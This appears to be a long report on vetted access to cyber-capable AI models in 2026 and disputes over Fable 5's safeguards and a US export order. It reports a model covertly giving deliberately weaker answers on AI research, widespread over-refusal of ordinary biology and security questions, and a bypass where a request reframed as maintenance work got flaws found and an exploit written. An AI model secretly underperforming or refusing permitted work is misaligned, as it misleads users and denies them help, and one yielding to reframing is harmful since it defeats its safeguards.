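For two months after the launch, organisations privately lobbied Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 2 June the company admitted about 150 more, bringing the total to roughly 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new organisations came from more than 15 countries and from industries largely absent from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. They reportedly included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity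 program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

The new list addressed part of Schneier's complaint about missing specialists, but Anthropic's criterion still favoured large organisations. Anthropic chose organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers broke it, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Few independent researchers maintain such software. Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, Glasswing had reached one in a thousand of them.

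It's unclear how much the lobbying achieved. Anthropic credited the expansion to weeks of work with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government, and had said in April that it planned for the programme to grow. Outsiders can trace an argument from a petition to the Copyright Office into the resulting rule, because the Office must publish petitions and answer them. They can't do this with private requests to Anthropic, and successful applicants have little reason to describe how they succeeded.

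### Why admission divides a community

Vetted access gives security firms an option besides protest and silence, which is to apply. Suppose full access is worth 10 to a firm. Joining a public protest costs the firm 2 and has a one-in-five chance of opening the model to everyone, while applying costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The protest is worth $0.2 \times 10 - 2 = 0$ and the application $0.5 \times 10 - 1 = 4$, so the firm applies. If it is accepted, it already has full access, and protesting would cost it 2 for other people's benefit.

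The firms most likely to be admitted, which are mostly large and well connected, have the least reason to protest, though AI companies would have listened to them most. Hirschman described a similar loss of influential critics on Nigeria's railways, where dissatisfied customers switched to trucks, but here the provider keeps the customers.

Members also gain when few companies are admitted, because membership then sets them apart from competitors in sales pitches. When Anthropic accepted the security company ArmorCode into its verification programme in August, the trade press covered it (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*). Another vendor advertised its admission in *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program*.

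This argument rests on incentives, but members did complain to the provider, with some success. OpenAI said that its August model addressed feedback from security researchers who kept getting refusals from the previous version. These complaints concern how well the tool works for those who have it, and do nothing for people still without access.

### OpenAI's tiers from August

On 10 August OpenAI reorganised its scheme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders. This tier gives them the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters that screen security requests. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber for people whose authorised work includes writing exploits or attacking systems to test them. Approved individuals can apply to both tiers, but need a hardware security key.

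OpenAI measured the difference with requests for advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, and its predecessor completed 57.3%. Blue therefore adds almost nothing for this kind of work, but the test leaves out the everyday defensive tasks OpenAI designed Blue for.

Alongside the tiers, OpenAI committed $1 billion in September to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). But its newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, again went first to a small number of approved customers when it was released on 5 November, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

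Governments had also become involved in vetting by then. In June, OpenAI limited an early release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the US government's request and gave officials its partners' names. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the default because it kept the best tools from defenders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*.

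### Anthropic's tiers from October

Anthropic had announced a second scheme in April, the Cyber Verification Program, for security professionals whose work its public safeguards blocked. At first it loosened the safeguards only on less capable models. (The limits on the public model Fable 5 caused a separate dispute.) On 6 October Anthropic merged it with Glasswing and opened Mythos to three tiers of users. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the terms as they stood in early December:

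| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, reviewed together with the US government |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
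| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access. In Anthropic's own test of multi-stage attacks, Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

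Independent researchers gained a good deal from this. Nearly all of them had been unable to use Mythos in April, but now those with a paid account could apply. However good their record, though, they could not get permission to write exploits unless they joined or founded an organisation. A small testing firm has to show a year of business registration, two certified testers and a sample of recent work. Individuals need a passport or similar document, and perhaps a live selfie, to reach even the lowest tier. This applies even to researchers who work under aliases, as the L0pht hackers did when they testified to the Senate in 1998. Most members must also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, which is awkward for anyone who has promised a client confidentiality.

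Maintainers received more help than before. In August Anthropic offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026), and in October it offered free scans of their projects (Anthropic, 2026). But their main difficulty was now checking and repairing flaws rather than finding them. Todd reports that Glasswing partners confirmed at least 129,000 vulnerabilities in four months. A separate public ledger of Anthropic's own findings listed 2,736, with 202 marked as fixed.

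The October tiers brought access closer to what Schneier had asked for. Critics can claim only part of the credit, because Anthropic had promised verification on the first day and OpenAI was competing for the same customers. His call for compulsory disclosure and audits went unmet, although Anthropic published more about its findings and OpenAI let American and British government institutes evaluate GPT-5.4-Cyber.

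Anthropic's November announcement of Mythos 5.2 invited organisations in biomedical research, as well as those in cybersecurity, to apply. Biomedical researchers need a separate route because approval for security work loosens only the cyber safeguards and leaves those for biology in place at every tier.

### Refusals and appeals

Under the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may refuse applicants if it cannot confirm who they are or thinks a government could force them to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. That caution is as much a political judgement as a technical one, since these contractors would also call themselves defenders.

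Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, and keep any lower tier they qualify for. Anthropic's instructions describe no appeal to anyone else. The company can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. Longpre and colleagues, who wanted an open appeals process, objected to nearly the same phrase in 2024. Neither Anthropic's instructions nor OpenAI's Daybreak announcement gives the number of applicants rejected, so outsiders cannot check whether most of them are small applicants.

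## Protests against Anthropic's own limits on Fable 5, June to November 2026

Anthropic's vetting schemes were for access to Mythos. Most professionals had to work with Fable 5, the public version, released on 9 June 2026. It runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but with classifiers that pass requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. AI researchers, people working in biology and medicine, and security practitioners all objected to Fable 5's limits. Anthropic met the AI researchers' main demand within a day. Biology users waited two months, and security practitioners got a stricter model before a looser one.

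### The hidden limit on AI research

Anthropic also put a limit on Fable 5 that users couldn't see. When they asked for help building frontier models, such as setting up the machines for a large training run or designing AI chips, the model gave deliberately weaker answers.

*Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an Interconnects article by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the description of the limit in the original system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic could rewrite the user's prompt, steer the model by changing its internal signals as it worked, or add a small set of trained weights. Some early prototypes caused distress in which the model's reasoning failed repeatedly, but Anthropic reported none in the version it launched. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman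 (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the limit to the company's fear of speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to build competing models, but a contract does little to stop people willing to break it. Anthropic later also cited national security, saying it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips.

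Anthropic explained the secrecy only after the protests, in a statement reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). The company said that users can probe a visible limit by rewording a request until it gets through, so such a limit has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden limit could be narrower and released quickly, with very few false positives.

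Press accounts disagree on whether Anthropic had disclosed the limit. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that the model's documentation did not mention it. The original system card did state that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user", and the card's changelog for 11 June confirms that an earlier version described them. But the card was 319 pages long, and the launch announcement did not mention the limit. The announcement listed only the limits on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), and promised that users would be told whenever those applied.

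### Objections from AI researchers

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic's lead would grow. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, he proposed that the leading company instead promise not to use its model for frontier work and let everyone else use it. Howard thought this would stop the frontier from advancing "by definition", but a rival could use the model to build a better one. His objection to the policy still holds, because Anthropic said it was worried about the pace of AI development but exempted itself, the company in the lead.

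Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify a monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that people building AI to fight cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help too. Anthropic said the limit was narrower than that and would not affect most AI research.

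Lambert accepted the visible limits on cybersecurity and biology, which he thought Anthropic was entitled to set. He objected to the model becoming less capable in his own field without notice. He asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests openly, as it did for the other subjects.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, defended most of Fable 5's safeguards and Anthropic's right to keep rivals from using its model against the company. But in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he called the secrecy a "no good, very bad move". He also noticed a tension within the system card. Anthropic listed the risk that its models might undermine research at other AI companies, yet it designed the hidden limit to make Fable 5 less useful for that research.

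Mowshowitz's main argument was about trust. In his illustrative numbers, the hidden limit would weaken about 30 answers out of 100,000 requests, while a visible limit might have to catch 300 because it needs a wider margin against people who probe it. But if the limit is hidden, anyone who gets a poor answer to a machine-learning question may suspect sabotage, and users might worry about 3,000 requests. He thought the visible limit would do less damage, even though it would affect ten times as many requests.

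### The reversal

On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the limit visible. A spokesperson apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". Fable 5 would now pass flagged requests openly to Opus 4.8. Developers using the API would get a refusal with a reason, and could choose to have the request passed on automatically. By 11 June Anthropic had rewritten the system card to match.

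Anthropic kept the limit and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, so some AI researchers may have lost access to help they had been getting under the hidden version. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely. Lambert praised the speed of the change but said it did not fully repair the broken trust.

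The protest almost certainly caused this change. Anthropic had planned to make the hidden limit more precise after launch, but had announced no plan to reveal it to affected users. The company adopted roughly the remedy Lambert had suggested on the first day, though many critics wanted the same thing and nothing indicates that his article persuaded the company.

Anthropic also gave up very little. It kept the restriction and already had a system for visible fallbacks in the other subjects. It also had a strong reason to avoid a long quarrel with developers, since it had filed confidentially to go public just over a week before the launch.

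### Biology and health questions

Anthropic had blocked almost all biology requests at launch because biological knowledge is dual-use. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom, so a request from a drug developer can resemble one from a poisoner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company accepted that there would be many false positives because the alternative was delaying the model's release by weeks or months.

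*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by a user called seconds0, tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 120 questions from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them, and Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Blocked by Fable 5, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
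| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included what happens to a giraffe population when the environment starts to favour the tallest, how cells use the energy from electrons, and why infrared light is useful for studying organic molecules. The classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, although virology probably worried Anthropic more.

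The test was small, with only the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects, and it checked the classifier at one point in time, through Anthropic's coding tool. The overall block rate of 36% also depends on the mix of subjects, since all the blocked questions came from four of them, where the rate was 72% (43 of 60). But the classifier blocked all 15 school biology questions, which is hard to attribute to chance. If it blocked only half of such questions, the probability of it blocking all 15 would be about 1 in 33,000.

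Ordinary users reached the same conclusion less formally. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, the blocking became a running joke, and some people's sessions stopped mid-task.

On 7 August Anthropic updated the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own tests. It had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed requests from blocked ones, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It asked internal and external experts to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still blocked harmful and dual-use research.

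False positives probably fell by more than 85%, because some of the original fallbacks were intentional. If 10 of every 100 biology fallbacks were intentional and Anthropic kept blocking those requests, a cut from 100 fallbacks to 15 would reduce false positives from 90 to 5, or by 94%.

The update to Fable 5 mainly helped patients, students and clinicians, who could now ask it about lab results, symptoms and coursework. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, the newer fallback model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Researchers in those fields needed vetted access, which Anthropic now offers through its Life Sciences Verification Program.

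Anthropic did not name the outside experts or say which rules they had changed, so their influence is hard to measure. The experts had, however, commented on the rules themselves, a more direct route than complaining online. Anthropic had promised at launch to narrow the biology limits as soon as it could, so users' complaints may have affected the timing of the change more than its direction.

### Security practitioners' complaints

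Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, was among the security workers who complained at launch. She said that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). Matt Suiche, of the security start-up Tolmo, found that asking for secure code was enough to get a user downgraded. He suspected that the classifier reacted to keywords but thought such mistakes understandable at that early stage, according to AIChief's *Security researchers raise alarms over Anthropic Fable's guardrails*.

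The keyword theory is probably too simple, because Fable 5 answered all 15 of seconds0's exam questions on computer security. The classifier may have reacted more to practical work than to the subject.

Anthropic's own tests support the broader complaint. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks carried out by typing commands, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safety refusal and continued with Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, 5.3 points above Opus 4.8's 82.7%, but Fable 5 scored 84.3%, so its users got only 1.6 points of that improvement. Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions with a fallback covers all users, most of whom do nothing like this work.

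While some security experts wanted looser limits, Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* quotes concern within the field that the safeguards might not be strong enough.

The government took the second view. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July after the export order, it had a new classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges.

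### What Fable 5 could do for security work

After the return, Anthropic published its rules for security requests, in four categories:

- **Prohibited:** writing malware, for example, or hiding from antivirus software.
- **High-risk dual use:** penetration testing, bug bounties, writing exploits, and finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. Fable 5 was meant to block these too.
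- **Low-risk dual use:** finding flaws that other models can find, for example. Anthropic expected to allow many of these requests but still blocked "a large fraction" as a precaution.
- **Benign:** debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs and investigating captured malware. Any block here was probably a mistake.

Practitioners could now check refusals against these rules. A defender who was refused help analysing a log could report an error instead of arguing about policy. But bounty hunters learned that Fable 5 was blocking their work on purpose, while Anthropic was inviting them to report jailbreaks through HackerOne.

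Under Anthropic's rule on finding flaws, Fable 5 may look for a flaw if other widely available models can find it, so the rule permits more as rival models improve. It also means the best public model gives defenders little advantage over other models in finding difficult flaws.

In July, TechCrunch reported that vetting schemes and guardrails were hindering both defenders and researchers who study attacks, according to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*. Researchers at the network company Cisco named the problem in Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* and advised security teams to record how often models refuse their requests and to plan for refusals, because few teams can afford to run a frontier-class model themselves.

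On 21 August Anthropic still described Fable 5 as blocking dual-use security work. It offered defenders Mythos 5's results instead of direct access to the model. Its large business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and suggest repairs, but could not ask it for anything else. Anthropic reasoned that someone who receives only a repair or an alert has much less opportunity to misuse the model than someone who can prompt it.

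Fable 5.1, the next version, loosened the limits for people working directly with the model. It let them look for flaws but not write exploits, and Anthropic claimed 60% fewer false positives. These limits suit software maintainers better than testers of other people's software, who often have to write an exploit to prove that a flaw matters.

Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, is again the same model as its Mythos counterpart with safeguards added. In some fields the safeguards have little effect on its performance. It scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, against 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On the same page, Anthropic gives cybersecurity scores for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2, and directs security teams who want the fuller capabilities to the verification programme.

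### Protest, planning and competition

Anthropic had said on launch day that the classifiers were stricter than ideal and that it would narrow them. Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management, told Fortune the same before the protests began. The company also keeps Fable 5's traffic for 30 days and uses it partly to find false positives, so it had its own information about mistakes. Anthropic would probably have done much of the loosening in biology and cybersecurity anyway, which makes it weak evidence that protest works.

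Competition gave Anthropic another reason to loosen its limits. In June, AI researchers had few better models to turn to, since even critics such as Lambert called Fable 5 the smartest model available to the public. From August, OpenAI's Daybreak tiers gave security practitioners an alternative. Anthropic widened its own vetted access in October, but no record shows how much of that was due to OpenAI's offer, the complaints or Anthropic's original plan.

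Of the three groups, those seeking easier and less risky changes mostly got them sooner. Anthropic could make a limit visible with an announcement and a system it already had. Loosening the biology classifier meant rewriting and retraining it without letting through requests that might help someone make a weapon. Loosening the cybersecurity classifier carried a similar risk, and the government had just taken the model off the market over a jailbreak.

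One criticism of the quick reversal is that it rewarded pressure over evidence. After a day of angry posts, and without any new measurement of harm, Anthropic replaced a design that by its own account produced very few false positives with one likely to block more harmless requests. But biology users, who had a measurement showing that Fable 5 blocked questions about giraffes, waited until August. Other groups could conclude that protesting angrily gets faster results than collecting data, and a company that gives in to outrage over a harmless limit might also do so when the limit is necessary.

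The criticism is weaker than it looks, because nobody outside Anthropic could have gathered evidence about the hidden limit. Fable 5 displayed its refusals, so the user who tested biology questions could count them, but no outsider could count answers that were secretly worse. Mowshowitz reports that many people didn't believe the 0.03% figure. The reaction was also a kind of evidence, since it showed Anthropic that users' trust would suffer more than the company had expected. The criticism would have more force if Anthropic had dropped the limit altogether, as Willison wanted, since the posts contained no evidence that helping rivals build frontier models was safe.

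## The 2026 export order on two Anthropic models and the security experts' letter

Researchers at Amazon found that Fable 5 blocked too little, even as security workers were complaining that it blocked too much. Amazon's findings reached the White House two days after the launch, and a day later the Commerce Department issued the order that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Security experts published a letter of protest that weekend, and the government lifted the order after 18 days.

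### From launch to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

Some officials wanted export controls before Fable 5 launched. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had threatened Anthropic with them a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation had access to Mythos. The White House said the organisation had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites press reports that the organisation was a South Korean telecommunications firm, and that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan the company cut off the firm's access soon after officials asked.

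Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and says it had the government's explicit approval. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports a weaker claim from a person close to the company, that officials had received several notices of the release and had not objected.

On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was on a call with White House officials about something else when he mentioned that his researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those from other companies, according to Herrera and Nolan. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon's warning looked odd because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, but a person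 familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett (2026) that the company was answering a government request for feedback (*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap*).

Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other senior officials met on Friday morning. They then held three calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and pressed him to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. The two sides disagree about how much warning he had. One official described hours of talks starting early on Friday. People close to Anthropic said officials first asked for Amodei around noon and at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

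Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

### How a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never applied one to the use of an AI model. Officials can also issue them quickly. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the letters, unlike export licences, don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, S&P Global (2026) reported.

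The order shut out Americans in four steps:

1. Anthropic needed a licence to export either model to any country, or to release it to any foreign national.
2. As under the encryption rules of the 1990s, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counted as an export to that person's own country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export".
3. A Canadian programmer in Seattle therefore counted as a foreign destination, and so did Anthropic's own foreign employees.
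4. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time.

The order was apparently meant to cut off American users. When Amodei called Lutnick that night to say the order meant taking the models offline, Lutnick answered that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Congress had passed no law letting officials approve or recall AI models, but they got the same result with an export rule.

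The order's legal basis was weak. It cited two powers, one over emerging technologies essential to national security and one over exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick named the military intelligence risk in the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that this risk had some factual basis, given what the models could do, but finds no precedent for restricting every foreigner in every country because of it. The law firm also notes that in three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. A bill to extend the department's authority to remote access was still before Congress.

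A user of a hosted model receives only its answers, not the model itself. The government's best reply would be that a rival could collect enough answers to train a copy, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the rules on deemed exports already exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code.

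No judge ruled on the export order. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Daniel Bernstein's earlier suit over encryption had also lost its purpose when the government gave way.

### Four readings of Amazon's report

Amazon has not published the report. Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 code with security flaws, some already public and others planted for the test. The model refused a direct request for a security review, but when given what looked like ordinary maintenance work, it identified several flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

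Officials took this as evidence that the safeguards had failed. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had the NSA check Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". A spokesperson told Wong (2026, *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*) that the bypass was "very serious" but the details were classified.

Amazon said almost nothing in public beyond confirming that governments often ask its advice on security risks. Jassy's reported remark about all the leading models is hard to reconcile with an order against one company.

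Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said it produced only routine defensive work. When Anthropic later tested this claim, several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, who had helped renegotiate the export rule on intrusion software in 2016 and 2017, denied that it was a bypass. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she argued that finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is the daily work of defenders. A model must be able to identify flaws in code to repair them, she wrote, so removing that ability would make it worse at repairs. She told Wong that Anthropic was not paying her. However, her company helps clients handle vulnerability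 reports, work that AI models speed up, and she saw the report only because Anthropic, a party to the dispute, gave it to her and asked for her opinion.

Anthropic's tests address only part of the officials' worry. Only the safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, whose hacking abilities Anthropic itself had thought too dangerous to release. If weaker models can find the flaws Amazon used, those flaws were easy to find, but Fable 5 might still have found much harder ones by the same method. Alex Stamos, who organised the experts' letter, replied that Amazon did not claim to have achieved anything like that, such as a search through an entire operating system or a complete attack. If officials had further evidence, it is among the details they classified.

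### The letter

Stamos's group dated its letter Sunday 14 June and addressed it to Lutnick and Cairncross. The signatories asked them to lift the order and to commit to an open, scientific way of assessing AI risks. They made four main claims:

- Models like Mythos are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".
- Other models, some of them Chinese, could do what Amazon had reported.
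- Fable 5's protections were so strict that security workers had joked about them on launch day.
- Taking good tools from defenders is dangerous when adversaries are advancing quickly.

The first and last claims are in tension, because defenders lose little by going back to Opus 4.8 if Fable 5 is nothing special, and attackers would want Fable 5 too if it is the best tool available. Stamos dealt with this better than the letter did in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*. He said Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs and stood out most at writing working attacks, which Fable 5 blocked. Fable 5 could still help with defence, such as automating the detection of intruders. This makes the letter consistent only if the safeguards hold, which the government disputed.

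Moussouris noted that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, and that colleagues had signed the letter without seeing it. Anthropic's tests later supported the letter's claim about the report, but Anthropic was also the company with the most to gain.

The letter had more than 40 signatures on the Sunday evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*. It had nearly 80 on Monday, according to Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported nearly 150 by Tuesday 16 June. Far fewer people signed it than the 47,000 who signed the Clipper petition, but Stamos was inviting security leaders, not the general public. Early signatories included Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security firm Veracode; the computer scientist Paul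 Vixie; Joe Levy, the chief executive of Sophos; and Aaron Grattafiori, a security researcher at Nvidia.

Many of the signatories had commercial reasons to sign. Stamos's employer, Corridor, is an AI security start-up, and vendors that build on the best available model are worse off when they lose access to it. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models. But the signatories' interests did not fully match Anthropic's. The letter's central claim was that Anthropic's most famous product was less exceptional than people thought, which a lobbyist for the company probably would not have argued. Stamos also told Hendrix that Anthropic had partly created the situation by "playing up" Mythos.

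### Four demands on regulation

The signatories also said that any future AI rules should rest on scientific evaluations, with input from industry and academia, and come from a democratic rulemaking process. They said officials should enforce the rules openly and fairly and give companies time to fix problems, and that the rules should restrict no more than public safety requires.

Stamos explained the third demand with an example from aviation. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounds a Boeing plane, Boeing knows which rule it has broken and what it must do for the plane to fly again. Anthropic faced "a standard that's never been written down", so it could not know what would satisfy the government. He proposed a standard under which officials would act only if a model could produce complete, working attacks, because finding bugs had become easy.

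He believed Anthropic had already made small changes to its classifier. To resolve the immediate problem, he would have told Lutnick to "call that a victory", lift the order, and then write proper rules. He doubted that rules on models would achieve much in the long run, because anyone can download an open-weight model. He thought regulators should start with harm to consumers, such as apps that make fake nude pictures and chatbots that encourage suicide.

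### The government's case

Officials talked more about how Anthropic had behaved than about what Fable 5 could do. They said the company had released the model knowing it could be jailbroken, had failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June, and had dismissed Amazon's findings instead of fixing the problem or pausing access. "They screwed us," one told Axios. Bracy quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with ...". David Sacks, an investor who advises the administration, wrote that weekend that the issue was serious but "should be easily resolved", and that the ball was "in Anthropic's court".

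The administration also answered the charge that it had singled out one company. An official told Axios that other models had not reached Mythos's level, and that any that did would have to go through the government too. This position is coherent, but it depends on the power of the underlying model, while the evidence that prompted the order concerned work that weaker models could do.

Stamos suggested that either officials worried about cybersecurity had overreacted to something they didn't fully understand, or officials wanted an excuse to punish a company they disliked. The company's history with the Pentagon lends some support to the second explanation, though a White House official insisted that the Pentagon dispute was unrelated. The NSA's earlier push for controls suggests a third possibility, that the security agencies already wanted to act and Amazon's warning gave them an opportunity.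 Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

Officials then attacked Moussouris, telling Axios that after the shutdown Anthropic had enlisted an expert they viewed as a "radical Democrat". They added that Chris Krebs, whom President Trump had fired as head of the government's cybersecurity agency, had celebrated her. Calling her a radical Democrat leaves out much of her career. She had helped create the Pentagon's bug bounty, and the export exemptions she worked on in Vienna were adopted in December 2017, during Trump's first term. When the Commerce Department issued the order, she sat on one of its technical advisory committees.

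Peter Haas's account of expert influence assumes that uncertain officials will turn to people who can explain a problem. Officials did so in 2016, when they took Moussouris to the negotiations. In 2026 they relied on experts inside the government and treated her as a political opponent, so they did not have to answer her technical argument.

### Talks and settlement, 14 to 30 June

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by the Sunday the letter appeared. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended without agreement, according to Herrera and Nolan. Amodei and Trump sat at the same G7 round table in France on Wednesday, and on Thursday Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal. Also on Thursday, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for his legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan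 Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown handled much of the technical argument with government specialists. The company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. A US official told Axios that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate and made the company do more.

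On 26 June Lutnick exempted trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The exemption covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, returned to approved users while Fable 5, the public version, stayed offline. Lutnick lifted the rest of the order on 30 June, in a letter to Brown, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

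Anthropic's main concession was a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The government also settled for less than it had reportedly asked for. According to press accounts in mid-June, officials were demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which security experts thought impossible.

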